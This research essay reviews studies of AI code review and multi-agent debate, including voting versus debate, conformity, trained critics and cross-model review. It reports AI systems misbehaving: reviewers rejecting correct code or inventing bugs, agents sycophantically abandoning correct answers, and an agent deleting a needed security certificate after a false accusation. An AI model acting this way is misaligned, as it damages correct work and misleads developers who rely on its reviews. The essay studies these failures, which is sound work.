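Much of what AI reviewers write leads to no change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. AI agents started 56% of the conversations, and about 85% of those ended without a reply. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. The agents' comments were also harder to read.

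Cynthia and colleagues report much higher figures for comments that developers marked as resolved: 73% for Copilot, 67% for Cursor and 55% for Codex. But a developer can mark a comment as resolved after rejecting it, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the finished program contained a matching change. A rejected comment still takes time to read and check. Developers were more likely to act on comments that were shorter or included a ready-made code change.

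*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human involvement in the review of 84% of agent-written pull requests, though people may have looked at some without commenting. When people do respond, their effort can be wasted. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 agent-written pull requests and found that 28% merged immediately, but agents often abandoned others after receiving feedback.

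Some maintainers have started to label low-quality AI contributions as "slop". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests labelled this way in a search of 10,000 popular projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them accounted for about 42% of the total. Other projects may receive similar requests without labelling them. Maintainers typically closed these requests within three days, usually without giving a reason, which saves them effort but leaves contributors to guess why.

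Other projects set conditions in advance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey most often said it would help to expect authors to check their own changes before asking for a review. The Cisco study offers some support for this. Reviewers there found hardly any defects in code that authors had annotated before the review. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had found the defects themselves while writing the notes, and that the notes had not made reviewers careless. An AI agent can now write such notes in seconds, so they no longer show that a person has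 checked the code.

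## Does arguing make AI systems' answers better?

AI reviewers already write more comments than people can check, so a team might have several agents argue over a verdict before anyone reads it. Disagreement helps human groups when their members know different facts. Agents in a debate usually receive the same question and are often copies of one model, so they have less information to exchange. Their answers still differ, because each step of a model's reasoning is partly random, and one agent may find something the others missed.

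### Debate compared with a vote

In the usual form of multi-agent debate, *N* agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over *T* rounds, and then vote. With *T* = 0, this procedure is a majority vote. If a debate beats a single agent, the gain may come from asking several agents rather than from their exchange.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and debate separately. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% and a vote 76.9%. A debate in which all agents read each other's answers averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0% for a single agent, 72.4% for a vote, 69.3% after two rounds of debate and 67.6% after five.

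The gap between the vote and the two-round debate in Qwen's average comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%, which was worse than a single agent. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still beat the debate when arithmetic was excluded. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on the two benchmarks the researchers tried.

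### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of belief like the one in their study of labelled answers. In this version, the weights are counts, and each time an agent reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's count, no matter who gave it.

Suppose three agents are judging whether the voucher change can produce a negative total, and the correct answer is yes. One agent has a count of 3 for yes and 2 for no, so it answers yes with probability 3/5, or .6. It now reads the answer of a peer with the same belief. With probability .6 the peer answers yes, the counts become 4 and 2, and the agent's belief in yes rises to 4/6. With probability .4 the peer answers no, the counts become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief after reading is

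.6 × 4/6 + .4 × 3/6 = .4 + .2 = .6

which is where it started. The same holds for any number of peers. If the agent's counts add up to *S* and its belief in the correct answer is *p*, its count for that answer is *pS*. Reading *n* answers that are each correct with probability *p* adds *np* to this count on average and *n* to the total. The expected belief is (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*.

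Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The belief may move a long way in any particular debate, but the rises and falls cancel out over many debates. By contrast, if five agents are each right with probability .6, independently of one another, a majority vote is right 68% of the time, and with 25 agents it is right 85% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be right whenever the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

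That gain depends on the agents making different mistakes. If discussion brings all five to the same answer, voting afterwards is no better than asking one agent, which is still right only 60% of the time. Discussion can therefore cancel the benefit of a vote without making any agent less accurate, which may be why more rounds lowered the averages.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agents choose from a fixed set of answers, with probabilities that match their counts.
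- They give every answer they read the same weight, whatever the reasons behind it.
- The peers whose answers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself.

The last assumption holds in every round if the agents are copies of one model and all read each other's answers, but not when a weak agent talks to a strong one. If the peer in the example had counts of 4 and 1, the first agent's expected belief would rise from .6 to about .63 and the peer's would fall from .8 to about .77, so their average would stay at .7. Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant in expectation even when agents differ.

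The assumption of equal weight is harder to accept, because debate is supposed to help by letting agents respond to better reasons. An agent that produces a fifteen-pound order with a negative total has given a better reason than one that merely approves the code. But models may not respond to the better reason. In these experiments, the average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as it would if agents mostly counted answers.

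### How one good answer can win

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove nearly the opposite result from different assumptions. In their model, each answer comes from an interpretation of the task, and an agent uses its peers' answers as evidence about which interpretation is right. An answer counts for more when it is much more likely under one interpretation than under another.

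Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that totals in the voucher code can or can't go negative. One peer describes an order whose total falls below zero, an answer that is nine times as likely if totals can go negative. Two other peers approve the code in general terms, and each of their answers is one and a half times as likely if totals can't go negative. The combined odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1 in favour of the defect, so the agent now gives the defect a probability of 0.8. A majority vote among the three peers would have approved the code by two to one.

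Under the theorem, a debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers if five conditions hold. The right reading must lead to correct answers more often than any wrong one, and the question itself must fit the right reading best. No agent can rule out any reading completely. The agents' answers must be independent of each other once the reading is fixed. At least one agent's first answer must fit the right reading better than it fits any other.

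Some of these conditions are hard to meet. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that answers may not be independent if agents copy one another or share strong biases. On hard questions, all the agents may start out wrong. A model also has to recognise strong evidence, but the agents in the arithmetic test often turned a nearly perfect set of first answers into a worse one.

In experiments where seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds, debate beat a vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lost in six and tied in one. Most of the differences were small compared with the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six benchmarks, including 4 points on one that involves choosing which of two replies follows an instruction better. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 8 points on a set of reasoning problems. Many of these benchmarks involve judging an answer rather than producing one,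 so they are more like code review than arithmetic is.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible. Discussion doesn't improve answers on average when the agents are equals who only count answers, but it helps when one of them has a correct answer that the others can recognise as better. A single accuracy figure for a benchmark mixes both kinds of case.

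### Corrections and collapses

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) compares the majority answer before and after each debate. It counts a change from wrong to right as a correction and a change from right to wrong as a collapse. In the GLM-4.6 test, three copies of the model answered 200 multiple-choice questions and then discussed them for three rounds.

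| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 collapses |
| Wrong before debate | 5 corrections | 43 |

The debates changed whether the group was right on 11 questions, even though overall accuracy fell only from 76% to 75.5%.

Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 debates. For the 6,525 debates between openly available models, they calculated the effect of stopping every debate and keeping the first majority answer. This would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Stopping every debate would be worthwhile only if a collapse did more than 3.2 times as much damage as a missed correction.

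These debates clearly beat a vote on the first answers, unlike those of Choi and colleagues. Ties may be part of the reason. Three agents can easily give three different answers, and the researchers then counted the alphabetically first one as the majority. If the agents settle on the right answer after discussion, this often counts as a correction even though no real majority was wrong. The alphabetical rule decided about a tenth of the majorities in the debates with public records. Such ties are less likely with five agents.

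Models also differ greatly in how often debate overturns a majority that started out right. It overturned none of these majorities for DeepSeek's model, 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 10% for Phi and an average of 25% for six Qwen models. How often a model revises its answers is a poor guide to this rate. Claude and Llama revised their answers about equally often, but debate overturned Llama's correct majorities four times as often.

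Most collapses, 149 of the 253, began in the first round of discussion. A team could therefore restore the original majority whenever the first round overturns it. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this rule prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. But all 74 came from four groups of debates in which models were especially prone to collapse. In the remaining groups, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

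### Discussion compared with a second look

An agent in a debate both reconsiders the question and reads its peers' answers. To separate these effects, a fair test also includes agents that reconsider the question alone.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of a small model under three conditions. In the first, the agents read their peers' answers and revised their own twice. In the second, each agent revised alone, with the same instructions and its own earlier answer. In the third, each agent read answers to unrelated questions, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect. All the teams then voted.

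All three models scored higher on both sets of questions when they revised their answers alone than when they debated, although the differences for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. On difficult questions about science, logic and accounting, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% alone and 60.7% after debate. On school mathematics with unusually large numbers, Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% alone and 20.7% after debate. It scored 24.7% when a single agent answered once, and 31.3% when agents were shown unrelated text. In every case, debate used more than twice as much text as revising alone, mostly because each agent had to read the answers of nine others.

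Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with models that reason at length before answering, and found the opposite. Agents that debated gave more correct answers than agents that revised alone in all eleven combinations of model and task, though the difference was clear in only seven. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions and reconsidered those on which they had disagreed. The team's vote was equally accurate whether the agents reconsidered alone or read their peers' answers and reasons, but reading them took 57% more text.

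| Study and model | Vote on first answers | Second look alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna: Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | – | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna: Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | – | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Hao and colleagues: GPT-4o, general knowledge | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Li and colleagues: gpt-oss-20b, general knowledge | 69.2% | 72.0% | 73.3% |

Several differences between the studies may explain this pattern. Bertalanič and Fortuna used weaker models and gave them few tokens for reasoning. On the mathematics questions, each agent had 350 tokens for an answer and saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so it might see a wrong result without the step that would reveal the mistake. The reasoning models in the other study could use at least 16,000 tokens.

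With three agents, debate often breaks ties that private revision leaves unresolved, and Li and colleagues counted unresolved ties as wrong. Under this rule, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate in a wider set of 12 comparisons. When they instead gave each tie the average credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of revising alone. Much of debate's advantage in these tests therefore came from breaking ties, which a team could also do by asking one more agent.

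*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), a study of questions about social norms in different cultures, also suggests that how a team decides can matter more than persuasion. Two models exchanged feedback once, and a third model then judged between them. In 20 of 21 settings, the judged answer was more accurate than the answer a model reached by reflecting alone. The debating models' own final answers were both more accurate than reflecting alone in only nine settings. However, the judge was a larger model, so it may have contributed its own knowledge.

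### Why agents give way when they are right

Researchers often blame collapses on sycophancy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task.

They also measured how often agents fail to make use of a correct answer that one of them already has. They took debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, and counted the share that did not end with everyone right:

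failure rate = debates that did not end in correct agreement / debates that began in disagreement with a correct answer present

The rate was 86% for pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents answering common-sense questions and 49% for groups of three. This test is stricter than counting collapses, because a debate fails it if even one agent still disagrees with a correct majority. It also can't distinguish an agent that deferred to a peer from one that was unsure and would have changed its answer anyway.

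Hao and colleagues separated these explanations by giving each agent three chances to revise the same first answer: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their reasons as well. If the agent changed its answer when alone, they called this instability. If it changed only after seeing its peers' answers, and switched to one of them, they called this strict conformity. If it switched to a peer's answer only after seeing the reasons too, they put it in a third group.

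On questions where the agents had disagreed, 37% of answers changed without any contact with peers. Of the remaining answers, 29% changed when the agent saw its peers' answers.

| What changed the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second look alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 |

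Conformity did slightly more good than harm, since peers can be right. Agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasons became slightly less accurate. Reasons may still help individual agents, since individual accuracy was highest when agents saw them. But the group's majority answers did not become more accurate. Compared with a second look alone, reading peers' reasons turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right majorities wrong.

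Instability varies with the model and the wording of the request. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. So a request for a second look may cause some of the changes that a researcher would otherwise attribute to social pressure.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) found the same in a panel of seven different models that judged whether programs were correct. The models agreed unanimously on 43% of programs before any discussion, and on 84% after each reconsidered without contact. Unanimity rose to about 90% when they saw only each other's verdicts and about 94% when they also saw the reasons. In the main experiment, one round of debate changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. The models changed about as many verdicts in each condition,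 and peers mainly influenced the direction of the changes. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones, 90% of changes still went towards the majority of the random verdicts.

Majority pressure can help or harm, depending on whether the majority is right. Hao and colleagues gave agents sets of four peer answers and controlled how many were right. The agents' accuracy was 6% when none was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. In Hu and colleagues' theorem, one correct answer can be enough to guide the group, but agents in this experiment seldom accepted a correct answer when the other three were wrong.

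Li and colleagues tried to measure whether models respond more to arguments or to numbers. They asked a model a question, challenged its answer in eight ways, and recorded how often it changed. The challenges contained counterarguments of four strengths. Each came either from a single source or with the added claim that two other agents agreed with it. Let *a* be how much more often the model changed its answer for the two stronger arguments than for the two weaker ones, and let *s* be how much more often it changed when others agreed. The score is

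*s* / (|*s*| + |*a*|)

with a tiny constant added below the line so that it is never zero. If strong arguments change 60% of answers and weak ones 30%, then *a* is .30. If agreement raises the rate from 40% to 50%, then *s* is .10 and the score is .25, which means that arguments matter more than numbers. The score was positive for 21 of 22 models, so agreement among others made nearly all of them more likely to change.

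But this sensitivity did not explain which models collapsed in debate. Across 14 models, the extra effect of agreement had a rank correlation of only .02 with the collapse rate. The share of answers a model changed for any reason had a correlation of .86, and the model's accuracy before debate had a correlation of −.79. Frequent collapse thus seems to reflect low accuracy and unstable answers more than unusual sensitivity to agreement.

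Models can also express agreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 questions about politics and society. When the models were instructed to be friendly, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% when the instructions were hostile. Yet over 90% of the models' final choices were the same as their first. The models may have been more stable than older ones, or questions of opinion may give them less reason to change. Either way, a polite tone in a discussion between agents is weak evidence that any of them has been persuaded.

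### Different models and different roles

Mixing models has improved debate only slightly so far, though it should help if copies of one model share the same blind spots. Yao and colleagues found that two Qwen3-32B agents and one Llama-3.3-70B agent scored 73.0% on general knowledge questions, compared with 72.1% for three Qwen agents and 70.4% for two Llama agents and one Qwen agent. In pairs, the mixed team did slightly worse than two Qwen agents. Adding a different model seems to help only if it doesn't add too many wrong answers. Shu's panel used seven different models and still became nearly unanimous after one round.

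Copies of one model can also play different roles in a team. Choi and colleagues had copies act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer to answer medical questions. They scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by vote. But on school mathematics, a team that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% after debate and 93.7% by vote. Yao and colleagues varied how agreeable the agents were. Teams did worst when all their members were highly agreeable, and best when they combined agreeable members with others who readily disagreed.

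Making one model's answers more random does not have the same effect as adding different knowledge. When Bertalanič and Fortuna increased the randomness of Qwen's answers, the agents disagreed more at first, but on mathematics they then adopted the most common answer even more often. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine hardly reduced this tendency, and debate still did no better than revising alone.

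### Confidence and other changes to the rules

Agents could give more weight to peers who are more confident in their answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary debate lacks both varied initial answers and calibrated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers an agent gives with 80% confidence are right. An agent that can see its peers' calibrated confidence has a reason to follow a minority that is more likely to be right.

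Uncalibrated confidence may be worse than none. The small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study were extremely overconfident in every condition, and debate made their confidence less predictive of which answers were right. They also tended to copy the most confident peer, but they saw that peer's answer first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of position.

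Choi and colleagues changed the rules for revision instead. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, but a vote without any discussion reached 76.9%. An ideal version, in which an agent never gave up a correct answer, reached about 83% after three rounds. This shows how much agents could gain by keeping their correct answers, but the method requires knowing those answers in advance.

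It is difficult to block only the bad changes without knowing which answers are right. Hao and colleagues tested a method that made agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers without using that information. It prevented helpful changes along with harmful ones, and the researchers detected no gain in accuracy.

### Debating only when answers differ

The remaining option is to hold fewer debates. The GPT-4o agents in Hao and colleagues' study disagreed on only 1,048 of their 4,900 questions, so a team that debates only when its agents disagree can skip debate on nearly four fifths of the questions. *ARMOR-MAD* uses this rule with a mixture of models. The agents answer separately, the system starts a debate only if they disagree, and the debate ends once their answers converge.

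Yoa and colleagues start with one agent and add others only if its answer seems uncertain. They measure uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. If any word was improbable, or if several alternatives had similar probabilities, a second agent challenges the answer and the first one revises it. If the revised answer still seems uncertain, another agent offers support, and a stronger one may follow. According to the researchers, this matches the accuracy of larger debates while using close to the computation of a single agent.

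They also prove that the gain is at least the share of questions on which the first agent is unsure, times the chance that a consulted peer has a useful correct answer, times the improvement from reading that answer. For example, if the agent is unsure about 20% of questions, a peer can help with half of those, and reading the peer's answer raises accuracy on that half by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them is right. An agent that abandons correct answers under pressure would break that assumption.

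A team can also decide when to end a debate. Hu and colleagues stopped each one once the spread of right and wrong answers across the group had hardly changed for two rounds in a row. Most debates settled within four to seven rounds of a possible ten, and stopping then lowered accuracy by about a point at most. By then, the agents were usually either all correct or all wrong.

Disagreement is a good sign that a debate could change the result, but it doesn't show whether the result will get better or worse. Li and colleagues found that disagreement among the first answers was one of the best warnings of a collapse, but it can also come before a correction. Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. If every agent wrongly believes that another file catches negative totals, a team that debates only disagreements will accept the voucher change without discussion.

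## What happens when one AI system reviews another's code?

Researchers can score a code review more directly than most debates between agents because they can run the program. A review has produced a fix if the draft fails its tests and the reviewed version passes, and a regression if the reverse happens. The change in the overall pass rate reflects only the difference between fixes and regressions, so reviews that repair five programs and break five others leave it unchanged.

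### Critics trained to find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that this model scored highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to identify a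 real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and passed on fewer invented ones.

Later critics learned from what happened to the code. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic when the coding model's revised program passed its tests. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trained the critic alongside the coding model, so that the critic learned to recognise the mistakes the coding model was currently making. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critics gave only high-level advice to larger coding agents, which raised six agents' resolution rates on real software issues by 5.6% to 16.0%.

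*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues that AI systems now write more code than people can check thoroughly, so automated review is a necessary safeguard. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that reviewers did much better with access to the whole code repository than with only the changed lines. Most experiments on AI review use short, standalone programs, so they omit the difficulty of reviewing code that depends on a larger repository.

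### Claude and GPT-5.5 as each other's reviewers

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in every combination of writer and reviewer on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

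| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by either model clearly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, though this effect was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .046). The mixed team with Claude as reviewer scored 89.7%, and the one with GPT-5.5 as reviewer scored 82.8%, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .14). The two teams had different outcomes on only 18 problems, of which the team with Claude as reviewer solved 13. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence about how review changed each model's drafts than about which model should write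 and which should review.

No arrangement with a reviewer beat Claude working alone. Claude's own solutions cost about $0.23 per problem, while a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review cost $0.44 and passed slightly less often. A team free to choose which model writes the code would have had no reason to add a reviewer for these problems.

Xiang and colleagues also read some of the changes. One of the 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading a solution. In one regression, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a median with a different data structure, and the new version failed. The researchers had the impression that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when it was unsure, while Claude repaired one part and kept the rest, but they did not count how often either happened.

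The instructions may have encouraged such rewrites. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, and to output a program every time, without first deciding whether the draft needed any change. The reviewer's version then replaced the draft automatically, whereas a human author whose reviewer proposed a new data structure could reply that the old one worked.

### When a review pays

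The fixes and regressions can be turned into a rule for when to add a reviewer. Let *p* be the share of an author's drafts that already pass, *f* the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *r* the share of passing drafts that the reviewer breaks. Review gains (1 − *p*)*f* and loses *pr*, so the pass rate changes by

(1 − *p*)*f* − *pr*

This is positive when

*p* < *f* / (*f* + *r*)

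The right-hand side is the break-even rate. If the author's drafts pass more often than that, the review does more harm than good.

GPT-5.5 solved 83 of the 116 problems, so *p* is .716. Claude fixed 26 of the 33 failing drafts and broke 5 of the 83 passing ones, which makes *f* .788 and *r* .060. The change is

.284 × .788 − .716 × .060 = .224 − .043 = .181

or 18.1 percentage points. The break-even rate is .788/.848, or 93%, far above GPT-5.5's actual pass rate.

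Claude solved 106 problems, so *p* is .914. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the 10 failing drafts and broke 13 of the 106 passing ones, which makes *f* .300 and *r* .123. The change is

.086 × .300 − .914 × .123 = .026 − .112 = −.086

The break-even rate here is .300/.423, or 71%, and Claude's drafts were well above it.

GPT-5.5's break-even rate of 71% is not fixed, because both *f* and *r* change with the author of the code. With its own drafts, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of 33 failures and broke 6 of 83 successes, for a break-even rate of 90%. A strong author's few failures are probably on the hardest problems, where the reviewer is likely to fail too. Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failing drafts but only 30% of its own, although the 30% is very uncertain because it comes from 3 fixes in 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. A team has to measure *f* and *r* for the pair of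 models it intends to use, on its own kind of work.

The rule also gives a fix and a regression equal weight. If breaking a working checkout does *k* times as much harm as leaving a broken one unrepaired, the break-even rate becomes *f*/(*f* + *kr*). With *k* = 3, the break-even rate for Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5 falls from 93% to 81%, still above 72%.

Xie and colleagues report the other extreme. Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that wrote the code, solved only 7.88% of a set of hard contest problems. When the same model criticised its own work without special training, revision fixed programs for 2.30% of all problems and broke programs for 1.82%. Revision broke almost a quarter of the correct programs, but the pass rate still rose slightly because so few programs were correct to begin with. The break-even rate, the initial pass rate above which revision would break more programs than it fixed,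 was just under 10%. With a trained critic, revision fixed programs for 4.73% of problems and broke them for 0.85%, which raised the pass rate to 11.76% and the break-even rate to about 32%. Three rounds of criticism and revision raised the pass rate to 15.15%.

Test results can lower *r* directly, because they show the reviewer which programs to leave alone. When Xie and colleagues let the untrained model see test results before writing its critique, it caused no regressions and matched the trained critic's pass rate. In *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave a very small model a reviewer that explained why a program had failed its tests before another agent edited it. Their system solved 70% of one set of problems and 63% of another, compared with 62% and 65% for an earlier team of agents.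 The agents also debated their plans before writing code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reviewer.

### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer can only break a correct program after deciding that something is wrong with it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, call the tendency to find fault with correct code over-correction. They gave five models short programs, some correct and some with planted bugs, and asked whether each met its written requirement. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, while others also asked the model to explain any rejection, or to explain it and fix the code.

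The longer prompts usually made the models harsher. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one benchmark when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix. It also accepted fewer buggy programs, but it had accepted very few when giving only a verdict. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections cited an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Asking a model for a fix may suggest to it that the program has a bug.

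*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and also checked whether the programs labeled correct were correct. Many were not, so some reviewers had been marked wrong for finding real bugs. The code supplied for checking one of the benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them. Counterexamples also exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit with stronger tests.

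| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Correct programs rejected: explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, stronger tests, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, disputed labels checked individually | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The lowest figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Still, the newer models were much less likely to over-correct under the same scoring, and the effect of the longer prompt shrank to about two points once the labels were more reliable.

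In return for those two points, the code's author gets a fix and an explanation of the bug. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93% of the time, or 85% on the two most demanding sets of tests. Other models judged that almost every explanation identified the planted bug. But even a low rate of false rejection matters when most code is good. If 10 programs in 100 have bugs, Farrag's figures imply that a reviewer that explains and fixes would reject 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong.

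Some of these wrong rejections would do no damage. Of the fixes that reviewers proposed for programs that Farrag still considered correct, 29% failed their tests or did not run, and the rest left a working program. Multiplying that 29% by the 5.9% rate of wrong rejections gives a regression rate of about 1.7%. Reviewers fixed about 92% of buggy programs, so the break-even rate is 98%. These results are far better than GPT-5.5's with Claude's drafts, perhaps partly because Farrag's reviewers could approve a program without rewriting it. But Farrag's programs were also much easier, with short functions and planted bugs, and nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same problems.

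A reviewer that can run code may still reject correct code. Farrag tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6.2 Astra on 300 programs and let it run Python. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that had passed the audit, a few of which may have had real defects. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. Running the fix can show that the new version works, but not that the original was broken. A reviewer who suspects that a voucher program produces a negative total should first run the author's version on a fifteen-pound order.

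Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's fix, and withdraws the rejection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter cut the share of audited Python programs that reviewers wrongly rejected from 12.5% to 8.6%. Many of the rejections it kept were justified, because the original programs failed on unusual inputs.

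### Authors that accept false criticism

In ordinary code review, a false comment does no harm if the author rejects it. But agents often give in too easily. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* when they falsely blamed agents for faults in correct work.

Researchers built 365 tasks in which an agent either completed some work correctly or took over correct work with records of why it was done that way. The agent was then told, in a message or sometimes a project file, that the work had caused a later problem, but not what to change. The records supported the work, but the agent could not reach the outside system containing the fact that would settle the matter. The best response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

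The test covered fourteen recent models, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged its work in 60% of runs. In one example, someone blamed a website's security certificate for an error. The agent found that it had no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. Stronger models often did damage after finding the evidence in favour of their work, so searching better for evidence would not have been enough. Agents were also more likely to damage work they had just finished than work that came with saved evidence, which is another reason to keep a record of why the code is as it is.

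These figures probably overstate the danger in code review, because Mao and colleagues deliberately made the accusations impossible to check. In the voucher example, the programmer can test whether the total goes negative. The experiment is more like a case where a reviewer says the change will cause trouble with a payment provider's system, which the programmer cannot inspect. A safeguard that blocked risky changes cut the damage by 74%, but it relied on signals from the benchmark that an ordinary team might not have.

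### Adding a second reviewer

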